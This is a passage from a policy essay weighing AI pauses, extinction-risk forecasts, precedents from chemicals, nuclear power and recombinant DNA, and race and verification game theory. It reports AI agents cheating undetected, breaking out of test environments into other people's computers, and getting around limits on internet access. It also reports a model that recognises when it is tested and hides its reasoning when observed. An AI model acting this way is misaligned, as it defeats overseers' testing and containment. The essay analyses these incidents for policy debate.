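Christiano and the essay reach different conclusions, but both trace the break-in to rewards for undetected cheating. How more capable agents with the same training would behave matters more than whether these agents truly "wanted" anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a similar middle position. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes him as objecting to the description of the agents as "secret AI civilizations" but agreeing that they did unexpectedly bad things and that companies must greatly improve how they test and contain them.

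### Numbers that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) examine how a forecaster could justify an estimate of the probability of extinction. An insurer can calculate an accident rate from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar enough to loss of control over AI to calculate a rate from.

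A forecaster can also work from a theory. Astronomers have never recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but they have data on thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer larger ones are, and can calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin world agriculture. The Homeland Security Newswire article gives a similar example from 1942, when physicists working towards an atomic bomb calculated whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found that it couldn't. The article calls for the same discipline for AI. But the physicists already understood the relevant reactions fairly well, and nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI systems come to resist control.

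The remaining option is personal judgement, which people might trust in someone with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor show why a record doesn't help much with very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the true chance of some disaster is one in a million, she overstates it by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing reliably that her record was worse would take around 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another.

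Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors in estimating extinction risk from AI are overestimates. Under one common scoring rule, someone who rates a disaster at zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while someone who rates it too high loses almost nothing. People who already worry about extinction may also be more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, despite being paid to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and they say in a preface that the newer estimates are no more rigorous.

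Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the danger were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. A reader fairly objected that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and therefore don't examine reasons why the estimates might be too low. Price places it on people who want to dismiss the danger.

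The two positions are partly compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor show that nobody can establish that the chance of extinction is 10%, but by the same reasoning nobody can establish that it is below 1 in 10 million. An official who accepts both arguments can't use an estimate to justify a very costly measure or to dismiss the danger.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends expressing such a position with two figures, belief and plausibility, instead of a single probability. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports a claim, and plausibility is the share that doesn't count against it. If 5% of the weight of evidence points towards loss of control, 55% points against it and 40% points neither way, belief is 5% and plausibility is 45%. Officials can see from the gap how much they don't know, which a single estimate hides. They would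 still have to judge the weights, though, and people who disagree about probabilities will probably disagree about those too.

### What would count as a refutation

New facts about today's AI systems may do little to settle disagreements about the danger. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to analyse the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, but rarely about current facts. For example, Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

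The different arguments therefore need different tests:

- **Christiano:** his near-term warning would lose much of its support if AI research returned to its earlier pace. His account of the cause would be in trouble if developers found a way to stop systems from cheating, and could show that the systems hadn't merely learned to hide it.
- **The Breakthrough essay:** a released model that did serious harm against the wishes of both its user and its developer, with reasonable safeguards in place, would contradict its main factual claim.
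- **Narayanan and Kapoor:** a tested theory of loss of control, or a method whose forecasts of comparable events had proved accurate, would answer their objection. They accept that this is possible in theory but don't expect it soon.
- **Price:** a sceptic would have to show that the chance of catastrophe was below his limit, even after allowing for mistakes in the argument.

The last of these is almost impossible to meet for any new technology, which is a good reason to use Price's rule to decide what to investigate, not what to ban. Under the test implied by the Breakthrough essay, the evidence would arrive only after release, which would be too late to be useful if the first serious failure were irreversible.

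Philip Tetlock, who developed the study of superforecasters, is involved in the project that uses AI forecasters. According to Harford, these forecasters also predict smaller losses, such as a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can observe and use to score the forecasts. In principle, this could help people estimate the risk of large AI disasters, as small impacts do for asteroids, but only if large AI disasters have the same causes as small ones.

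An uneventful 2027 would be only weak evidence against the warnings about AI. If someone thinks Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year is as likely to be right as a sceptic's estimate of 1%, she has 50% confidence in each. If AI development then continues at full speed for a year without producing superintelligence, her confidence in Christiano's figure should fall to about 40%. After three such years, it should be about 23%, assuming the yearly chances stay the same. In *AI #194*, thezvi expects some people to treat one quiet year as proof that the warnings were worthless. He compares this with Nate Silver's 2016 election forecast, which gave Donald Trump a real chance when others gave him 1%. If Trump had lost, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility.

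### Missed warnings and false alarms

If nobody can calculate the danger from AI, earlier warnings might at least show which mistake governments usually make. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has 14 case studies in its first volume (2001), including asbestos, benzene and overfishing, and 20 more in its second (2013). In most of the cases, officials had credible warnings years or decades before they acted.

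A collection of missed warnings can't be used to estimate an error rate, but the editors did ask industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary. They heard about an American publication that listed some 25, but the people who recommended it declined to write up the best half-dozen for the volume. The second volume includes warnings that were still in dispute, and one of them, about a link between mobile phones and brain tumours, now looks weak. Lennart Hardell, who had done much of the research reporting that link, was the lead author of the chapter. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no such link.

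Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner made a more systematic search in a 2007 article in *Risk Analysis*. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as regulatory false alarms, and judged that only four deserved the name:

- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976;
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin;
- restrictions on irradiated food, as far as consumers' health was concerned;
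- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease.

In the other 84 cases, the danger was real or still in dispute, the government had never regulated it, the critics had defined it too narrowly, or the regulation had replaced one danger with another. Hansen and his colleagues concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle.

They accepted four of the 88 alleged false alarms as real ones, but that doesn't show what share of all precautionary measures was unnecessary, which nobody knows. Their standard makes false alarms hard to confirm. After a government bans a suspect chemical, scientists have fewer exposed people to study and less reason to study them, so a harmless chemical may stay "in dispute" forever. Missed warnings are much easier to confirm, because they leave victims. Tickner had taken part in the Wingspread meeting,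 so he wasn't neutral, although that doesn't make the classifications wrong.

The biggest omission is harm caused by precautions against real dangers. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects in 21 large cities, where prices rose by different amounts. People used less electricity where it became more expensive, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014, compared with about 1,232 deaths attributed to the evacuation around the plant. The 21 cities held 28% of Japan's population, so the national total was probably higher.

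Nuclear accidents are a real danger, so Hansen and his colleagues would probably have called the shutdown a trade-off between dangers rather than a false alarm. The deaths from cold count either way. The evacuation was also largely a precaution, and it killed far more people than radiation is known to have killed. But the study alone doesn't prove that the shutdown was a mistake, because it leaves out any accident the shutdown may have prevented. It also leaves out the deaths from burning more fossil fuel. If the shutdown removed a 5% chance of another accident as deadly as Fukushima, it saved about 62 lives on average, far fewer than the 1,280 lost to cold, though an accident upwind of Tokyo could have been much worse.

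### From chemicals and power plants to AI

The record of missed warnings applies only partly to AI. Inspectors could see workers made sick by asbestos, whereas warnings about losing control of AI depend mainly on a proposed mechanism and on incidents in which nobody died. The nearest precedent is probably the warning about CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted from theory that these gases would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing them in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Governments can therefore act sensibly on a mechanism before the damage is visible. But chemists could test the individual reactions in a laboratory, which gave the prediction a firmer basis than any current forecast about AI.

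Humanity survived every case in the record, so even a perfect count of past errors would be a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

The Japanese study applies best to AI that people already depend on. If a government suddenly switched off the systems hospitals use to read scans, patients could die while the hospitals looked for replacements. Stopping the development of more capable systems wouldn't cause the same kind of disruption, because existing ones would keep running, but it could still lead to deaths by delaying new medicines.

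Swine flu is a closer parallel to the argument about extinction, because experts warned of a possible catastrophe whose probability they couldn't calculate. The government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans. The epidemic never came, and several hundred people developed a paralysing illness linked to the vaccine. That doesn't prove the warning was unreasonable, since an unlikely disaster usually doesn't happen. The more useful criticism is that officials had enough evidence to make and store the vaccine, but too little to start injecting healthy people before the virus spread.

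In the 2026 incidents, agents broke out of their test environments and entered other people's computers, so companies need stronger containment whether Christiano or the Breakthrough essay is right about what comes next. The incidents alone don't justify a long halt to AI development, which would impose much greater losses. A government that ordered a halt would also have to rely on a forecast about more capable systems and would need good reason to think that the halt would make them safer.

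## Whether a pause could work and could be lifted

A pause in AI development makes people safer only if the dangerous work stops and somebody uses the time to make later systems safer. A pause that works could still do lasting harm if nobody can end it, because people would go without the benefits of safe AI.

### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) examines what restraint could achieve and how it could go wrong. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who speaks only for himself, thinks people need three things to develop advanced AI safely: methods for making each new level of capability safe, ways to measure the danger, and the ability to hold development back when the methods aren't ready. He calls this ability "capability restraint".

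Carlsmith argues for restraint on the grounds that safety work takes time, even if AI systems do most of it, and that a developer that reaches the next level too early may build something nobody can control. Opponents can deny that this is realistic. But if they accept that it could happen and still reject any serious restraint, he says their position for those cases amounts to "our plan is to die".

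Carlsmith calls the simplest form of restraint red-lighting, which just halts further progress. A fuller scheme would let safety research continue during the halt and include green-lighting, in which somebody approves the next step once it is safe enough. Carlsmith thinks restraint should probably include both, but they are harder to arrange between countries. Foreign inspectors can't easily judge whether an American model is safe without seeing algorithms that the United States wants to keep secret. Governments could start with a red light and settle the rest later, but if some progress continues despite the halt, they may have to settle it quickly.

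Carlsmith describes several ways in which restraint could backfire:

- Whoever runs an international scheme could gain great power over AI, especially if the scheme concentrates development in a few places.
- Democracies could give up their lead to authoritarian governments.
- A badly designed pause could turn the public against AI safety without making anyone safer.
- Progress could build up during the pause and then come in a sudden jump, as Bostrom also warns.

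He is much more confident about "building the brakes", which means giving governments the option of restraint in case the evidence of danger gets stronger. This is close to what Winter and Bullock want. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, made a similar case to Canadian members of parliament. According to openparliament.ca, he said countries can't yet make, verify and enforce agreements to stop advancing the most capable AI, and lack the political will to do so.

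The value of a pause also depends on its timing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the danger. The blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause may not provide the most time when it matters most. It proposes layered limits on the computing power used for AI research and a deployment tax based on a system's capabilities. Amodei's argument covers only technical research, however, and governments could have used a pause in 2023 to hire experts and learn how to inspect data centres.

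### Why developers race

Nearly every leading developer says it would prefer a slower pace if the others slowed down too. A simple game shows why they might race anyway. Two developers, A and B, each choose a slow pace or a fast one. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
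| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by going slowly. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by going slowly. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The situation is less bleak if the winner shares the danger. Suppose racing against a slow rival is worth only 2, because the racer might lose control of its own system. Each developer should then go slowly if it expects the other to do the same. If A puts the chance that its rival goes slowly at q, going slowly is worth 3q and racing is worth 1 + q, so A should go slowly when q is above one half. Distrust alone may therefore lead developers who take the danger seriously to race.

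A company that pauses alone falls further behind when its rivals use AI to do AI research. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice, explains in a podcast episode that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. The same pause could put it several months behind a rival whose AI systems could do all of the rival's research. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work.

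Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, opposes a unilateral stop because less careful rivals would catch up. He adds that a company needs a lead before it can add extra monitoring, or delay when something looks dangerous. Mechanize, a company trying to automate work, sponsored his post, though he says this didn't influence his views. His argument counts against a long pause by the leading companies alone, but it supports a short delay by a company with a large enough lead.

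### What verification would change

Inspections help in the second version of the game because they give each developer a reason to trust the other. In the first version, they have to make cheating worse for a developer than keeping the agreement. Suppose A and B agree to go slowly, and each will start racing if inspectors catch the other cheating. A cheater gets 4 if nobody notices and 1 if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability d, cheating is worth 4 − 3d on average, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement when d is above one third. Inspectors can therefore miss almost two thirds of violations and still deter cheating.

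They have to be quick, though. If a cheater gains enough of a lead before anyone responds to still get 2.5, inspectors must catch more than two-thirds of violations. Faster AI research raises the required detection rate because a cheater gains more each week.

Computing power is the easiest thing to check. Developers need huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a small group of suppliers and run in large data centres. Carlsmith thinks this gives governments considerable leverage. But algorithms are much harder to monitor, and better algorithms make any hidden chips more useful. Suppose a country hides 1% of the computing power needed to train a forbidden model. Those chips will be enough in less than seven years if researchers halve the requirement every year, or in a little over two if they halve it three times a year. A limit on chips alone may therefore work for only a few years.

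Without inspections, a country can break a treaty undetected. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union, which had ratified it, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Western governments learned how large it was only after a scientist defected in 1989. Large data centres are harder to hide than laboratories, but a government that signed an AI treaty could still lie about what it was running in them.

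### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 without an agreement that bound their rivals.

| Company | What it delayed or stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards |
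| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new model for research on its successor | 14 days per model |

Pausing to run more tests is of limited use if the tests don't work. OpenAI's August pauses, which Axios and the company's *Path to Astra* describe, gave it time to improve security and run more tests on its model Astra, but they didn't settle whether Astra was safe. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

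The September pause was broader. It followed an incident in which an agent got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. By November it was training frontier models again, without live internet access. OpenAI made this improvement alone, but NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company paused at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether rivals kept to similar standards.

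Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to make such restraint easier to sustain. His September essay, which links to an employees' letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training processes and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
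2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. Competitors who jointly agree to delay products could break competition law, so governments may have to grant exemptions, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and guard against secret violations.

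In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He argues instead for pacing, which means taking enough time to make models safe without halting training altogether. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei asks for laws that require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, slow AI's work on its own successors, and let regulators block dangerous models.

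The slowdown on self-improvement would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A fixed wait has more effect as AI research gets faster. If a new generation takes 120 days to develop, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 75% longer. If AI shortens development to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12% in the first case and 47% in the second. The actual slowdown would be smaller if older models continued the research during the wait.

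La Nación also reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to safety and alignment work, and that no security incident had prompted the six-week delay. Supporters can point to this as evidence that a company will sometimes hold back before anything goes wrong. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while trying to raise safety standards, and that this encourages other companies to do both. He considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the racing.

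On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of limit, one on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promises to publish its own progress on this measure. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. Companies can compare perplexity scores but can't tell from them what a model will try to do.

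The voluntary pauses lasted weeks, which was long enough to fix particular faults but far shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks is needed. Companies are unlikely to wait that long unless their rivals have to wait too.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has refused to impose such a rule. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. A few days later he and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says it includes steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty.

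The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. After President Xi's visit in September, Washington announced a hotline for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, officials could use the hotline to explain that the attack wasn't deliberate. The hotline doesn't require either country to slow AI development or let inspectors in.

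Amodei wants cooperation with China on safety while the United States continues to restrict exports of advanced chips. These aims partly conflict. Export controls give American companies more room to slow down without losing their lead, but China has little reason to accept a joint limit that would keep it in second place.

A large American lead could also create dangers. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that rival states might take extreme preventive action if they saw American AI as a severe enough threat. They suggest that the United States could lower this risk by demonstrating that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Restraint in how a country uses AI wouldn't by itself slow development. It might make an agreement on pace easier to reach, although rivals would find a promise about future use harder to check than the number of chips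 in a data centre.

The events of 2026 show that private warnings and voluntary promises haven't been enough to bring about joint restraint. Neither government has tried it, so those events aren't evidence that it would fail.

### Would development start again?

Some people worry more about whether a pause could be ended than about whether one could be started. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause could end AI progress for good. wolajacy attributes this progress to long-run improvements in chips and to currently growing investment, which depends on momentum. Investors who lose confidence during a pause may not come back, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than accepting even a moderate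 existential risk, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die anyway.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, had taken the opposite view three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). She thinks there is little risk that people would fail to restart AI development for an extremely long time, because if the technology is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will remember it and want it. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She also asks why people today should take great risks to keep the decision from future people, who will be just as able to make it.

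wolajacy's premises support a long delay better than a permanent end. Even if investment stopped growing, chips would continue to improve. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, a developer with a fixed budget could afford 100 times as much after about 17 years. Many people who are now old or ill would die before then, a loss that Bostrom's model of timing tries to measure, but humanity would still have the choice.

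Grace's argument is weaker against a legal ban that outlasts the reasons for it. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, there is a considerable chance that society will impose a ban with no end. The paper cites restrictions concerning human genomes, which it says governments may never lift unless enforcement becomes impossible. People who want a technology may still lack the votes to permit it.

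Some supporters of a halt don't want it to be permanent. Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that he and his co-author Nate Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They reject a choice between AI now and AI never, and want people to take the time to do it properly. Their position is consistent, but it doesn't give legislators a way to ensure that the halt ends.

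The fear that a pause would last forever also conflicts with the fear that some developers would soon evade it. If better algorithms make hidden chips more powerful every year, a worldwide halt will be hard to maintain for long. Both problems could occur together only if law-abiding developers stayed stopped while others broke the rules, which would be the worst result.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

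Biologists have lifted a research pause before. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared this might create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that could copy itself.

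Nobody had shown that these experiments were dangerous, so the letter was precautionary. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Scientists continued to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

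This supports Grace. The voluntary pause lasted about seven months, and investment grew rapidly afterwards. The biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976, and its method for making human insulin in bacteria led to an approved medicine in 1982. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at its universities in 1976, but it also lifted that restriction after a panel of residents studied the matter.

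An AI pause would be harder to start and to end than the one Berg's letter called for. The letter covered a narrow set of experiments in a field with few companies and little money at stake, and biologists could do other work in the meantime. They also knew what they needed to find out and could make the weakened bacteria within a couple of years. AI researchers don't yet have a reliable way to tell whether a capable model is behaving well only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

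### Reactors that took decades to return

Nuclear power is better evidence for wolajacy's view. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, although no national law forbade them to, and the industry lost much of its experience in that time. When a Georgia utility built two reactors at the Vogtle plant, they started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion.

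But precaution was only part of the cause. Orders for reactors had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and high interest rates made expensive plants harder to finance. Stricter safety rules added to the costs. Utilities could also burn coal or gas instead, whereas nothing else offers what people hope to get from superintelligence. France, South Korea and China continued to build reactors, so the knowledge survived there, but a worldwide pause on AI would leave no country where the industry kept practising.

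Japan is a closer parallel because its reactors already existed. After the Fukushima accident, operators needed approval from a new regulator, and in practice the consent of local governments, before they could restart them. Courts sometimes intervened. By the end of 2025, operators had restarted only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, and had permanently closed many of the rest. Officials can thus impose a pause quickly and then find that several other bodies have the power to prolong it.

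A pause can become something close to a ban because of the condition set for lifting it, as happened in California. In 1976 the state prohibited new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of highly radioactive waste permanently. Fifty years later, the country still has no permanent repository for waste from nuclear power plants. The companies that wanted to build couldn't meet the condition themselves because it depended on a federal decision.

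A pause on a new generation of AI would let people go on using today's models, so developers would still have income, engineers and data centres when it ended. Companies that had borrowed heavily expecting much better models could still fail, and suppliers might cancel plans for new chip factories.

Legislators could reduce the risk of a permanent halt by deciding in advance how it ends. A law might expire after two years unless they voted to renew it, which would put the burden on those who wanted to continue the pause. But it could expire before anyone had solved the safety problem. A law that lasted until developers proved their systems safe would avoid this but might never end. As a compromise, legislators could specify the tests, fund the research needed to carry them out, and require a public vote on a fixed date whether or not the results were in. Altman similarly wants limits on superintelligence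 to rise as confidence in safety and people's own abilities grow. Someone would still have to decide when they had grown enough, and that person should not work for a company waiting to build the next model.
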